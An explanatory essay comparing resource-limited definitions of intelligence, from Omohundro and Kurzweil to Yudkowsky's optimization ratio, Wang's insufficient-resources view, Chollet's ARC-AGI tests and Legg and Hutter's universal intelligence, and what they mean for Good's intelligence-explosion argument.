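# Intelligence as problem-solving under resource limits, and what it implies for a technological singularity

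## What is being claimed, and what do its terms mean?

An intelligence explosion is a hypothetical, rapid rise in machine intelligence to far beyond the human level, in which artificial intelligence (AI) does much of the work of making better AI. "Technological singularity", in its loose sense, means the break in history that such a rise would cause.

One argument for expecting an intelligence explosion starts from a definition of intelligence. Several researchers define it as the ability to solve problems, or to adapt, with limited time, computing power, data and knowledge. Some of them, and many others who share the idea, hold that a machine good at this would design better machines, which would design better ones still, until machines far surpassed people in intelligence. Versions of the definition differ in detail, but each is a proposal about how to use a word, so a person can accept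 one and still doubt the predicted explosion.

### Good's argument

The prediction goes back to the statistician I. J. Good, who imagined a machine that far surpasses even the cleverest person at every intellectual activity (*Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, 1965). Designing machines is one of those activities, so "an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines". Good concluded that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow, and that people would not need to invent anything else.

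Good put this in three sentences, and the philosopher David Chalmers filled in the steps in *The Singularity* (2010). He begins by supposing that people build a machine more intelligent than any of them. It is better than they are at designing machines, so it can design one more intelligent than the best that people can design. Since the first machine is itself a human design, it can design a machine more intelligent than itself. The same reasoning applies to the new machine and to each one after it, so if every machine does what it is capable of, the result is a series of ever more intelligent machines.

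The philosopher Toby Ord notes that the repetition is only implicit in Good's own wording. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) uses the now common term for it, "recursive self-improvement", in a broad sense. The term covers an AI that edits its own files, an AI that builds a new system from scratch, the early stage at which people still do nearly all the work, and cases in which the gains soon fizzle out.

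Good's definition implies that a superhuman machine would be a superhuman designer. It is uncertain whether anyone can build the first such machine, and whether the latest machine could always design a better one. Good also doesn't specify how large each improvement would be or how long each round would take, so a series of ever more intelligent machines could improve very slowly.

Good attached a condition to the remark about the last invention. The machine must be "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control", but Chalmers's quotation ends just before this condition. *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), an essay by the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge, quotes the full passage, along with Good's forecast that an ultraintelligent machine would more probably than not arrive within the twentieth century. Vinge complains that Good captured the essence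 of the runaway but did not follow up its most disturbing consequences. Good was wrong about the date but closer on the design, expecting the first such machine to contain "vast artificial neural circuitry". Today's leading systems run on artificial neural networks.

### What "singularity" can mean

The word "singularity" was applied to technological progress before Good wrote. In 1958 the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam recalled a conversation with John von Neumann about technical progress that seemed to approach "some essential singularity in the history of the race". Chalmers credits the spread of the term to Vinge, who used it in a 1983 magazine article and again in the 1993 essay, and to the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who wrote the popular book *The Singularity Is Near* (2005). *An overview of models of technological singularity* (Sandberg, 2009) lists nine uses of the term, and most of the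 confusion comes from mixing three of them.

Kurzweil uses "singularity" to mean a break in history. The Kurzweil Library's *The Six Epochs* (2005), the opening chapter of his book, describes a period of technical change so fast and deep that human life will be "irreversibly transformed". Kurzweil adds that the growth rates will stay finite and will look like a rupture only to people who have not enhanced their minds.

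For Vinge, the singularity is mainly a point at which people can no longer predict the future and "our models must be discarded". His 1983 article, quoted at length in Transpolitica's *What is the Singularity?*, compares this point to the centre of a black hole. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI, explained the reasoning behind this view in a post for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (2007): you must play chess as well as a chess computer to know where it will move, so you must be at least as clever as a superhuman mind to know what it would do.

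In mathematics, a singularity can be a point at which a quantity becomes infinite. *Can Intelligence Explode?* (Hutter, 2012) uses the word in this strict sense, to mean infinite change in a finite time, and reserves "intelligence explosion" for intelligence that rises rapidly far beyond the human level. Hutter, a computer scientist, expects the laws of physics to rule out such infinite change. Sandberg found few if any authors who think infinite progress is plausible, and warns that critics have dismissed the whole subject as unphysical because they took the name literally.

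Yudkowsky observes that the strong forms of the popular views of the singularity contradict one another. Someone who predicts the date of a future invention by extending a smooth curve of past progress cannot also hold that the world after superhuman machines is unpredictable, or that progress will speed up beyond the curve once such machines exist. Chalmers uses "singularity" in a middle sense, to mean an intelligence explosion through Good's mechanism, whether or not it involves infinities or ever faster computers.

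### The resources that can run short

Any definition of intelligence that mentions limited resources needs a list of them. For a computer the main ones are these:

- Time is how long the system has before its answer is due. A driverless car has a fraction of a second in which to brake, while a program that looks for a mathematical proof may have weeks.
- Compute, short for computing power, is the amount of calculation available. It depends on how many chips the system has, how fast they are and how long they run.
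- Memory is how much the system can store and get at while it works.
- Data are the examples it learns from, such as text, images and the results of its own trials. Ord points out that the available data are thin on whatever people cannot easily put into words.
- Knowledge is what the system has to go on when a task begins, whether programmers wrote it in or earlier learning put it there.
- Energy is mostly electricity, for the chips and for cooling them. A phone has a battery, and a data centre has a connection to the grid of a certain size.

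A system can often make up for a shortage of one resource by using more of another. For example, a chess program can store the right move for every position with only a few pieces left, which takes a lot of memory but saves almost all the time a search would need. So saying that a system "does more with less" means little unless we know which resource it uses less of.

AI developers use compute in three ways. Training compute builds a model, the program produced by learning from data. Inference compute runs the finished model whenever it answers a question or works on a task. Experiment compute tests research ideas, often by training small models and comparing them.

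A widely used measure of what the resulting systems can do is the time horizon, which the research organisation METR introduced in 2025. It is the length of task, in skilled human working time, at which an AI succeeds on half its attempts. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* explains that testers run a model about eight times on each task and record how long people need for the same tasks. They then fit a curve relating the model's chance of success to the human time, and the horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses 50 percent.

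The name "time horizon" misleads many readers. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* states that the figure measures how difficult a task is, not how long an AI can work alone. AI agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they can do. According to a post by METR (2026), horizons rose about sixfold in the nine months after the measure appeared. The post's author also thinks many people overstate how precise the measurements are.

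### Four patterns of growth

"Explosive" growth can mean several things. To show the differences, each row below gives the size of a quantity month by month, starting at 10.

| Pattern | What happens each month | Start | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | Add 10 | 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 | 50 | 60 | 70 |
| Exponential | Double | 10 | 20 | 40 | 80 | 160 | 320 | 640 |
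| Super-exponential | Multiply by 2, then 3, then 4 and so on | 10 | 20 | 60 | 240 | 1,200 | 7,200 | 50,400 |
| Singular | Grow so as to pass every number before month 6 | 10 | 12 | 15 | 20 | 30 | 60 | no finite value |

Exponential growth has a constant percentage rate, here 100 percent a month, and is easy to underestimate. In the chapter at The Kurzweil Library, Kurzweil describes a man whose lake is less than 1 percent covered by lily pads. While he is on holiday, the pads double seven times and cover the whole lake.

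In super-exponential growth, the percentage rate keeps rising, but the quantity is still finite on every future date. In singular growth, Ord's name for the last row, the quantity grows without limit as it approaches a fixed date. For most of the six months its values are the smallest in the table, and at month 5 they have only just caught up with the linear row. A day before the end the quantity is about 1,800, and it passes the super-exponential row's 50,400 within the final hour.

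The percentage rate rises in both of the last two rows, so a rising rate alone is not enough to tell which kind of growth is under way. Ord gives the example of an intelligence measure that grows by 10 percent in one month, 20 percent in the next and 30 percent in the one after. A level of 100 would go to 110, 132 and about 172. If the pattern continued, the measure would never become infinite, though many readers would take those first months for the start of a singularity.

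Infinite growth can fit into a finite time if each doubling takes half as long as the one before. Chalmers quotes an argument about computer speed that Yudkowsky published in 1996, after an earlier version by the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff. Suppose that computing speed doubles with every two years of research, and that AIs as able as people take over the research. The first doubling takes two years. The AIs then run twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, and the one after that takes six months. Continued without end, the doublings take four years in total. The singular row in the table follows the same pattern, taking three months to go from 10 to 20, a month and a half to reach 40, and half that time to reach 80.

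Real processes would run into some limit first. In a few cases, though, a measure can become infinite without anything remarkable happening. An AI that gets 90 percent of its tasks right makes about one mistake in ten tasks, and at 99 percent it makes one in a hundred. At 100 percent the number of tasks between mistakes is infinite, but the system has only stopped making mistakes on tasks of that kind. Ord regards the time horizon as somewhat like this. An infinite horizon would mean perfect reliability on the sort of computer work in METR's tests, but the system might still learn slowly or lack originality.

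### Efficiency, self-improvement and pace

Good's argument runs together three things that can each occur without the others.

Efficiency is how much a system achieves per unit of resource on tasks it can already do. Capability is which tasks it can do at all, or how hard a task it can do. A programmer who rewrites a translation program to produce the same translations with half the compute has doubled its efficiency without changing its capability. The program has not improved itself, and this improvement need not lead to another. Adding machines increases the available resources rather than the efficiency with which they are used. Hutter contrasts an "inward" explosion, in which a fixed amount of matter becomes ever more efficient computers, with an "outward" one, in which more and more matter becomes computers of the same efficiency. Ord finds that recent growth models of AI research often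 track efficiency, and says that they therefore describe, strictly speaking, an efficiency explosion.

Self-improvement means that an AI does the work of improving itself, whatever the size of the gains. An AI might make itself 10 percent better, then another 5 percent, then 2.5, with each gain half the size of the last. This is recursive self-improvement in the full sense, since every version helps to produce the next, but the total gain would never exceed about 21 percent.

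Pace depends on how soon one improvement leads to the next, an interval Ord calls the generation time. It can be decades for a successor to today's most advanced chip-printing machines, months for a better way of training a model, or seconds for a change to the software around a model. Generation times can also shorten without AI, for instance when a company hires more engineers. An AI that doubled its abilities every generation, but always took a year to do it, would grow no faster than exponentially.

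## How is intelligence defined as solving problems with limited resources?

Good described the ultraintelligent machine by what it can do and left out the resources it needs. Several later writers proposed resource-limited definitions of intelligence, which take those resources into account. These definitions differ in which resource they treat as scarce and how they account for that scarcity, and the differences are large enough to reverse a ranking of the same three programs.

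### Solving problems on a budget

In *What is intelligence?*, the computer scientist Steve Omohundro (2011) defines intelligence as "the ability to solve problems using limited resources". His reason for including the limit is that many tasks that call for intelligence become easy with unlimited computation.

In mathematics, for example, a computer can check a fully written-out proof line by line without any insight. A beginner could therefore write a program that lists every possible text, shortest first, checks each one and stops at the first valid proof of a given theorem. If a proof exists, the program will eventually find it, but the search can take far too long. There are about 10<sup>170</sup> texts of 100 symbols drawn from a set of 50, compared with about 10<sup>80</sup> atoms in the observable universe. So although the program would prove at least as much as the best mathematician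 if it had unlimited time, it proves almost nothing under a deadline.

Omohundro concentrates on precisely specified problems, such as proving theorems, writing programs and designing faster computer hardware. The last two are also part of building better AI. The definition doesn't involve consciousness, and it covers vaguer tasks such as storytelling once someone states the effect they want, for example making a particular person laugh.

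Kurzweil had published a similar definition twelve years earlier, in *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999). He lists goals ranging from escaping an enemy to solving a puzzle, then calls intelligence the ability "to use optimally limited resources—including time—to achieve such goals". Here "optimally" modifies "use", not "limited".

Kurzweil does not argue for the resource limit at that point, but the rest of the chapter suggests why he includes it. He writes that "one key to intelligence is knowing what not to compute." In chess, looking one half-move further ahead multiplies the necessary computation by about five, so a program has to drop hopeless lines early. Each connection between human brain cells performs only about 200 calculations a second. That leaves little time for fresh thinking under pressure, so the brain stores earlier conclusions and recognises the situations they fit.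 A ten-year-old can catch a fly ball without solving the equations of its flight.

### What the best use of a limited budget would be

A system that is short of time cannot first work out how to use it "optimally," as Kurzweil puts it, because working that out also takes time. Planning how to work it out would take still more, and so on without end.

Herbert Simon, an economist and one of the founders of AI research, studied this problem in people in the 1950s. Economic theory at the time assumed that people list every option, work out the consequences of each and take the best. Simon objected that they have neither the information nor the calculating power to do this. His alternative, bounded rationality, means choosing sensibly given what one knows and can work out. Someone selling a house, for example, cannot know every offer that might come, but can set an acceptable price and take the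 first offer that reaches it. Simon called this "satisficing", which means searching only until one finds an option that is good enough.

Simon used the idea mainly to explain how people behave and did not explicitly define AI by it, as the computer scientist Pei Wang notes in *On Defining Artificial Intelligence* (2019). "Good enough" also doesn't specify the best possible performance with given resources. The AI researchers Stuart Russell and Devika Subramanian defined that optimum in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995). They first fix a machine with a certain speed and memory, a class of environments in which it will work, and a way of scoring the results. A program is bounded-optimal if no other program that can run on that machine has a higher expected score in those environments. In symbols, p* is bounded-optimal if V(p*) ≥ V(p) for every program p that the machine can run, where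 V(p) is the expected score of p.

This definition avoids the endless regress because it applies to the whole program and not to each decision. A bounded-optimal program only has to do at least as well overall as any other program that could run on the same machine. It need not find the best move or calculate how long to deliberate. One of Russell and Subramanian's examples is a machine that sorts letters by their handwritten postcodes. A larger recognition program makes fewer mistakes but takes longer, and a correct answer is useless once the letter has gone past, so the best program depends on how fast the letters arrive.

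Bounded optimality measures how well a program uses its machine, not how capable it is. The best possible chess program for a pocket calculator would be bounded-optimal but might still play badly. Exact optimality is very hard to achieve, so Russell and Subramanian offer a looser standard, asymptotic bounded optimality. Roughly, a program meets this standard if, on a machine faster by some constant factor, it would do as well as the best program does on the original machine.

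### Optimization power divided by resources

Omohundro, Kurzweil, and Russell and Subramanian hold resources fixed and judge a system by its result. Yudkowsky instead lets resources vary and divides the result by the amount used, which requires expressing the result as a number.

Yudkowsky (2008), in *Optimization*, measures a system's "optimization power" by how hard it would be to do as well by luck. He ranks all possible outcomes by the system's own preferences and finds the share that are at least as good as the one the system achieved. This share is the probability that a random choice would have done as well. Each halving of the share adds one bit of optimization power, so a system that hits a one-in-a-million target exerts about 20 bits.

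On this view, optimization power alone is not intelligence, because a system can gain it by using more resources. Yudkowsky recalls a senior AI researcher who suggested measuring an AI's intelligence by its memory, processing power and sensory input. Yudkowsky objects that this counts resources used as if they were results. He defines intelligence as "efficient optimization". Evolution made the butterfly, but he considers it stupid by human standards because it used so much time and material. A second post, *Economic Definition of Intelligence?* (Yudkowsky, 2008), makes the stronger claim that human engineers with 3.85 billion years and 10<sup>44</sup> experiments would far outdo biology.

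Muehlhauser (2011), in *Playing Taboo with "Intelligence"*, gives a more everyday reason for dividing by resources. He starts with the AI researchers Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, who define intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments and don't want the definition to mention resources. If Bill Gates gave you ten billion dollars, Muehlhauser writes, you could achieve many more goals in many more environments, but your intelligence would hardly increase. Dividing by resources corrects for the added money.

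Muehlhauser's definition keeps the requirement that intelligence work across a wide range of environments. A bee builds hives and a beaver builds dams, but a person can watch both and build a dam with a honeycomb structure. He calls intelligence "efficient cross-domain optimization", a phrase he takes from Yudkowsky. Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon use the same formula, optimization power divided by resources used, in *Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import* (2012), a paper on the case for expecting an intelligence explosion.

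Yudkowsky soon conceded that the formula isn't exact. The economist Robin Hanson had objected that simply dividing by resources makes little sense, and recommended a production function, which economists use to relate a system's output on a task to each of its inputs. Yudkowsky agreed that the division was "handwaving" and gave an example of how it fails. If one mind achieves 40 bits of optimization with a trillion operations and another achieves 80 bits with two trillion, the ratio is the same, but the second mind is probably much better designed. Doubling the number of blind guesses gains only one more bit on average, so a guesser that achieved 40 bits with a trillion operations would reach only 41 with two trillion.

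Yudkowsky did not accept Hanson's remedy either, because a production function works for inputs and outputs that come in interchangeable units, such as tonnes of steel or hours of computing. Essays don't come in such units. Two copies of the same essay are worth about as much as one, and nobody can say how many units of memory went into writing it. Market prices put everything on one scale, but they depend on investors' judgment, so a society of foolish investors would misprice things.

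Yudkowsky is left with a partial ordering. One system is more intelligent than another if it does better with the same resources, but some pairs of systems cannot be ranked. This weaker claim is sensible, but it gives up the single number that the formula seemed to provide.

A commenter on the same post raised a problem with the numerator by comparing two tasks for a computer, each with an output of ten million bits. In the first, all the bits must be the same. Only two of the 2<sup>10,000,000</sup> possible outputs qualify, so success counts as 9,999,999 bits of optimization. In the second, the bits must form a music file that sounds nice. Far more outputs qualify, so success counts as fewer bits. Yet a few lines of code solve the first task, and the music is much harder to write. Yudkowsky answered that the first task looks easy only because a person sees the short program at once, and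 that it would be harder for a system that could only try outputs at random. His answer defends bits of optimization as a measure of rarity, but it also means that they do not track difficulty for any particular kind of mind.

### Working with too little knowledge and time

In 1995, Wang defined intelligence as an information processor's capacity to adapt "while operating with insufficient knowledge and resources". This definition doesn't include a ratio or a fixed allowance of resources.

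The definition rests on a contrast between minds and ordinary programs. A programmer traditionally defines a problem exactly, finds a procedure that solves it and has the computer run it. This fails if nobody can define the problem exactly, if the system has no procedure for it, or if the procedure needs more time or memory than the system has. People face such problems all the time and still manage reasonably well. Wang suggests that "intelligence" refers to this ability.

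"Insufficient" has a precise meaning here. Knowledge is sufficient if the system already knows a perfect procedure for the problem, and resources are sufficient if it can afford to run that procedure. To work without them, a system has to meet three requirements:

- It is finite. Its speed and memory stay roughly constant over any period, and it has to manage them rather than merely use them up.
- It works in real time. A new task can arrive at any moment, not just when the system is idle, and every task has a deadline or at least some time pressure.
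- It is open to new tasks. It may meet any content that it can take in at all, including facts that conflict with its beliefs and jobs beyond its current skills.

Wang regards this as stricter than bounded rationality, because a system with limited resources can always have enough if it rejects every task it cannot handle. Wang's *A General Theory of Intelligence* gives the example of a procedure that needs three seconds. Stopping it after two seconds usually produces no result, and waiting four seconds longer than necessary does not improve the result. The procedure's time is limited, but the limit never forces it to compromise within its narrow job. Wang also finds bounded optimality too narrow, because a system that meets new tasks under unpredictable time pressure cannot simply pick one program from a given set and has to put a procedure together as it goes.

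Wang argues that a system can start a task without enough knowledge and resources and still complete it, because the shortage exists at the start, before the system can determine whether or how it will succeed. The requirement also concerns the system's overall situation, so it allows for the fact that some easy tasks will always need no more knowledge and resources than the system has.

The other half of the definition, adaptation, means using past experience to prepare for the future. Wang considers a system adaptive if it attempts this, even if it fails. If the world changes suddenly, a sensible adjustment can make things worse, but it was still adaptive. The opposite of intelligence is therefore "having a constant and invariant ability", which is instinct in animals and ordinary computation in computers. An intelligent system will not always outperform an instinctive one. In a stable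 environment, instinct is simpler and uses fewer resources, and in a chaotic one neither works. Intelligence has the advantage when the environment changes, but not too fast.

### Learning a lot from a little

François Chollet, an AI researcher then at Google, also bases his definition on learning, but returns to a ratio. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he argues that skill at a task is a poor measure of intelligence, because developers can produce skill by writing their own knowledge into a program or training the program on as many examples as it needs. Chess programs, for example, can beat every human player but can't do anything else. He therefore defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, taking into account what it knew at the start, how much experience it had and how different the new situations were from that experience.

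The formula behind this definition has three main ingredients:

- Priors are the part of a solution that the system already contained before it began to learn.
- Experience is the amount of new, relevant information that the system took in while learning.
- Generalization difficulty is how much of the solution the training examples leave open. It is zero if the simplest program that does best on the examples also solves the whole task, and it rises as the task demands more that the examples do not contain.

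Many courses of training could bring a system up to a chosen level of skill in a task. Each course contributes the generalization difficulty divided by the sum of priors and experience, weighted by the probability of that course. The system's score for the task is the sum of these contributions multiplied by the value placed on reaching that level of skill in the task. Its intelligence is the average score over all the tasks in question.

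Suppose two systems reach the same level on a task with a generalization difficulty of 0.6, and each began with priors of 0.1. The first needed experience of 0.2, so it scores 0.6 ÷ (0.1 + 0.2) = 2. The second needed experience of 0.5, so it scores 0.6 ÷ (0.1 + 0.5) = 1. The first is twice as intelligent on this task, although both perform it equally well.

Chollet's formula leaves out time, compute and energy, though he mentions that a different version could include them. A system that learned from three examples after a month of calculation would score as well as one that learned from the same three in a second. In this respect, his definition is almost the opposite of Omohundro's, in which computation is the main resource to limit.

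### Budget, ratio or condition

The definitions fall into three groups according to the role of the limit. In the first, every system gets the same resources, and the one with the better result is more intelligent. In the second, systems may use different amounts, and intelligence is the ratio of the result to the resources used. In the third, a system has to work under a shortage of resources to be called intelligent.

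| Source | What is scarce | Role of the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Simon (bounded rationality) | Information, foresight and calculating power | Fixed budget |
| Russell and Subramanian (bounded optimality) | Speed and memory of a given machine | Fixed budget |
| Omohundro | Resources in general, above all computation | Fixed budget |
| Kurzweil | Resources in general, including time | Fixed budget |
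| Yudkowsky; Muehlhauser and Salamon | All the resources a system uses | Ratio |
| Chollet | Built-in knowledge and experience | Ratio |
| Wang | Knowledge and resources, chiefly time | Condition |

Three hypothetical programs on identical computers show how much depends on the choice. Each gets the same 100 questions, with ten possible answers per question. Program A works at a steady pace and gets 90 right in ten hours. Program B gets 80 right in one hour and would gain nothing from more time. Program C gets only 20 right in one hour, but for every ten worked examples it studies, it gets 15 more right on the next new set of 100 questions. A and B do not improve with study.

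| Measure | A | B | C | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers with 10 hours allowed | 90 | 80 | 20 | A, B, C |
| Right answers with 1 hour allowed | 9 | 80 | 20 | B, C, A |
| Bits of optimization per hour used | 26 | 200 | 9 | B, A, C |
| Extra right answers per ten worked examples | 0 | 0 | 15 | C, then A and B together |

With a fixed budget, the ranking depends on the budget's size, and A overtakes B after just under nine hours. Neither Omohundro nor Kurzweil says how long a problem-solver should get, so their definitions can't rank A and B until someone sets a deadline. Bounded optimality also requires a description of the environment. If the questions changed every week and came with corrections, C might well have the highest expected score of the three.

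The ratio could be right answers per hour, which gives 9 for A, 80 for B and 20 for C. But a program that answered only the easiest question, in ten seconds, would then score 360 an hour and beat them all. Yudkowsky's bits avoid this problem, at least here. Random guessing would get 20 or more answers right about once in 500 attempts, so C's result is worth only 9 bits. A's 90 right answers are worth about 256 bits and B's 80 about 200. B still comes first per hour, but A moves ahead of C. Yudkowsky's fallback, the partial ordering, ranks B above C because B does better with either time allowance. It doesn't rank A against B or C, because A does worse than both in one hour and better than both in ten.

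C ranks first under Chollet's definition if A and B owe their scores to knowledge their programmers built in. We can't determine that from the scores alone. If B had started from nothing and reached 80 after five worked examples, it would rank above C, which needs 40 examples to reach the same score. Whether a program took one hour or ten doesn't affect the ranking.

For Wang, A and B are not intelligent at all, however many questions they get right, because their ability is constant. C adapts, but to count as intelligent it would also have to accept new kinds of task at any moment and cope with their deadlines. Wang has separately proposed measuring intelligence by the rate of learning, which would also favour C.

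### From Chollet's definition to the ARC-AGI tests

Nobody can calculate Chollet's formula for a real system because it depends on the length of the shortest program that solves a task, and no general method exists for finding that length. Chollet therefore published a test along with the definition. The Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now called ARC-AGI-1, approximates the formula by keeping prior knowledge and experience small and roughly equal for everyone.

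Each task in it usually has about three pairs of grids with coloured squares. A hidden rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second, for instance by filling in enclosed shapes or continuing a pattern. The test-taker has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. The tasks require only the sort of prior knowledge that young children have about objects, numbers, simple geometry and goals. Each task has its own rule, so practice on other tasks should help little. Chollet made 1,000 tasks and kept 200 of them secret.

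The score was the share of tasks solved, regardless of how much compute was used. In December 2024, ARC Prize, the organisation that runs the tests, reported that a preview of OpenAI's o3 model scored 75.7 percent within the official spending limit and 87.5 percent with about 172 times as much compute. ARC Prize now publishes the cost per task next to the scores, which lets readers weigh one against the other, but the score still measures only tasks solved.

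A harder set of grid puzzles followed in 2025. *ARC-AGI-2* (Chollet and colleagues, May 2025) reports that o3 scored 3 percent on it. Later models have scored far higher.

ARC-AGI-3, which the ARC Prize Foundation introduced in a paper of the same name in March 2026, replaces the puzzles with small interactive games. The player gets no instructions and has to work out the controls, the rules and the goal by trial and error. Later levels build on what the player learned in earlier ones. At launch, people could solve every game, while the leading AI models scored under 1 percent.

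Here a system loses points for every unnecessary action. For each level it completes, the scorers divide the number of actions in a human baseline by the number the AI took, and square the result. If the baseline is 10 actions, an AI that takes 20 gets 25 percent for the level, and one that takes 100 gets 1 percent. A system that finishes by trial and error may therefore score close to zero. The number of actions is a reasonable measure of Chollet's "experience", since each action gives the player new information about the game. Calculation between actions doesn't affect the score, so a system can still make up for slow or wasteful thinking with more compute.

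AI scores have risen steeply since the launch. Under the squared penalty, a score of 100 percent would mean that a model finished the games in roughly as few actions as the human baseline.

Suppose engineers raise a model's score by changing the software around it. Under Chollet's definition, how the gain counts depends on what the change supplies. Hints about how such games work would count as prior knowledge from the engineers and lower the model's measured intelligence. But a better way for the model to track its own earlier moves would add no knowledge of the games, so the higher score would be fairer.

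## Should resource limits be part of the definition?

Legg and Hutter argue in *Universal Intelligence* (2007) that a definition of intelligence should leave out resource limits. Their definition depends only on what a system achieves, and no computer could run the system that scores highest on it. Wang objects that coping with a shortage of knowledge and resources is what makes a system intelligent.

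### A definition with no budget

Legg and Hutter looked for what ten definitions of human intelligence, most of them by psychologists, have in common. In all ten, an individual deals with an environment, does well or badly at some goal, and cannot know everything about the situation in advance. Legg and Hutter concluded that an agent is intelligent to the extent that it can reach its goals in many different environments. An agent is anything that takes in information and acts on it, such as an animal, a person or a program.

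To express this mathematically, they treat every task as an exchange in turns. In each turn, the environment sends the agent an observation and a reward, a number for how well things are going, and the agent replies with an action. In one of their examples, a player guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads, and keeps the coins if the guess is right. With fair coins, the best guess is always one. If the coins are biased, a good player notices after a while and changes the guess.

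The universal intelligence of an agent is then:

Υ(π) = Σ<sub>μ∈E</sub> 2<sup>−K(μ)</sup> × V(π, μ)

- π (pi) is the agent, described as a rule that gives its next action for every possible history of observations, rewards and actions.
- μ (mu) is one environment. E is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and whose rewards never add up to more than 1.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment.
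- K(μ) is the environment's complexity, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity, for example, because a short loop can print it.
- 2<sup>−K(μ)</sup> is the weight of the environment. Each extra bit of complexity halves it.
- Σ adds up the weighted rewards over every environment in E, and Υ (upsilon) is the result.

Suppose one environment has a complexity of 3 bits and another has 10, so their weights are 1/8 and 1/1,024. An agent that earns half the possible reward in the simple one and nothing in the complex one scores 0.0625 across the two. A specialist that earns nothing in the simple one and all the reward in the complex one scores about 0.001. For the same reason, Legg and Hutter rank the chess computer Deep Blue below a very basic learning program that records which actions brought rewards and usually repeats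 the best one.

The weights come from Occam's razor, the principle that people should prefer the simplest explanation that fits the facts. Almost everyone continues 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10. A longer formula fits the same numbers and gives 58 next, but 58 would be a wrong answer on an intelligence test. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) accepts the link between intelligence and performance in many environments but rejects Occam's razor as a reason for the formula. Other weights would change many scores but would not add resource limits to the definition.

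Like Chollet's formula, Υ depends on the lengths of shortest programs, so nobody can compute it exactly. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, call it "only asymptotically computable", meaning that more computation gives better approximations but never the exact value. For a practical test, Legg and Hutter suggest a different measure of complexity that also counts how long a program takes to run. Time would then affect the weight given to each environment, but the agent could still think for as long as it liked.

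### AIXI, the ideal agent

Hutter had earlier defined an agent called AIXI, which achieves the highest possible Υ. On every turn it does the following:

1. It considers every computable environment that could have produced its experience so far.
2. It gives each one a probability based on that experience and on the weight 2<sup>−K(μ)</sup>, so that simpler environments start out as more probable.
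3. It works through every course that the future could take in each environment, for every action it might choose now and later.
4. It takes the action with the highest expected total reward.

In the coin game, AIXI would begin with every bias that a program can describe and shift its belief towards those that fit the tosses. Because it considers every possibility, no other agent can do better on average over the weighted environments. But no computer can run AIXI, because the second step needs K, which is not computable. Legg and Hutter add that the third step would be infeasible in practice even if K were computable.

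AIXI can be the most intelligent agent in this theory because the formula has no term for thinking time or memory. Two agents that choose the same actions get the same score, even if one needs a second for each choice and the other needs a billion years.

### The case against limits

Legg and Hutter quote several definitions of intelligence that include resource limits, including Kurzweil's and Wang's, and call the added limits "either superfluous, or wrong". If limits on computation are an unavoidable part of reality, as they seem to be, then every real agent is subject to them and a definition doesn't need to mention them. But if someone discovered a form of computation vastly more powerful than today's, Legg and Hutter argue, it would be odd to deny that machines using it were intelligent.

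They also ask the reader to imagine a rat that learns and solves problems as well as a person. Nobody would take its smaller brain as a reason to consider it more intelligent than a person. A rat's brain weighs about 2 grams and a human brain about 1,350, so dividing ability by brain weight would make this rat nearly 700 times as intelligent as a person with the same ability.

Legg and Hutter make a similar objection to a definition by W. D. Smith, which admits only problems that a computer can solve in a reasonable time (technically, polynomial time). They write that if a breakthrough let agents solve harder problems too, those agents would surely be more intelligent.

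They describe finding algorithms with the greatest "efficiency of intelligence", meaning the most intelligence per unit of computation, as a key goal of AI research. But they treat this efficiency as separate from intelligence itself, much as a car's fuel consumption is separate from its top speed. Agents that need less data do score higher under their formula, since learning from fewer turns lets them start earning rewards sooner.

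### Wang's reply

Wang answers them in *Intelligence under restriction*, a section of *A General Theory of Intelligence*. Wang agrees that every theory simplifies, but argues that a theory of intelligence that leaves out resource limits drops a defining feature of its subject. Wang says systems with limited and unlimited resources have "fundamentally different properties", and giving a limited system more resources does not necessarily make it more like an unlimited one.

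Unless a system has enough resources to follow a procedure that is known to work, it has to decide which facts to ignore, which tasks to put off and when to stop thinking and answer. AIXI never has to make these decisions, so it gives little help to anyone trying to build a machine that does.

Hutter describes "anytime" algorithms, which give better answers the more computation they get. In simple, well-defined settings, mostly search and planning, some of them reach the best possible answer in the limit. In more realistic settings, mostly learning, they level off below it. This partly supports Wang, since it is enough to show that limited systems need not converge on the ideal. But it doesn't show that Υ is the wrong measure for them, because a measure can still apply to systems that will never approach its maximum.

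Wang's other argument is about how people use the word "intelligence". All the intelligence tests that Wang knows of have an explicit or implicit time limit. People also don't usually think it intelligent to check every possibility and pick the best, which Wang says is "basically what AIXI does". Wang concludes that Legg and Hutter's definition addresses a different problem, not that it is wrong. Of the four standards Wang uses to judge definitions, Wang admires this one's exactness and simplicity but sees problems with its closeness to ordinary usage and its usefulness for research.

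Wang's definition doesn't divide by resources, so the rat gets no extra credit for its smaller brain and is a poor argument against him. The rat and the person both adapt with too little knowledge and time. The vastly more powerful machines are a better test. Whether resources are sufficient depends on the tasks, so even an enormous computer could be short of them if it accepted problems of every difficulty. A machine would fail to count as intelligent only if it had enough resources for everything it might meet, and Wang accepts this. Researchers often complain that people stop calling a problem "AI" as soon as a program can solve it. Wang thinks this is fair, because the computer then has all the knowledge and resources the problem needs, and ordinary computation is enough.

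### Exhaustive search and the giant table

Legg and Hutter come close to Wang's view of exhaustive search when they ask whether a child is as intelligent as an adult. They write that solving a problem in the very long run might not take much intelligence, because trying a vast number of solutions might eventually work. Intelligence therefore seems to be the ability to learn and adapt as quickly as possible.

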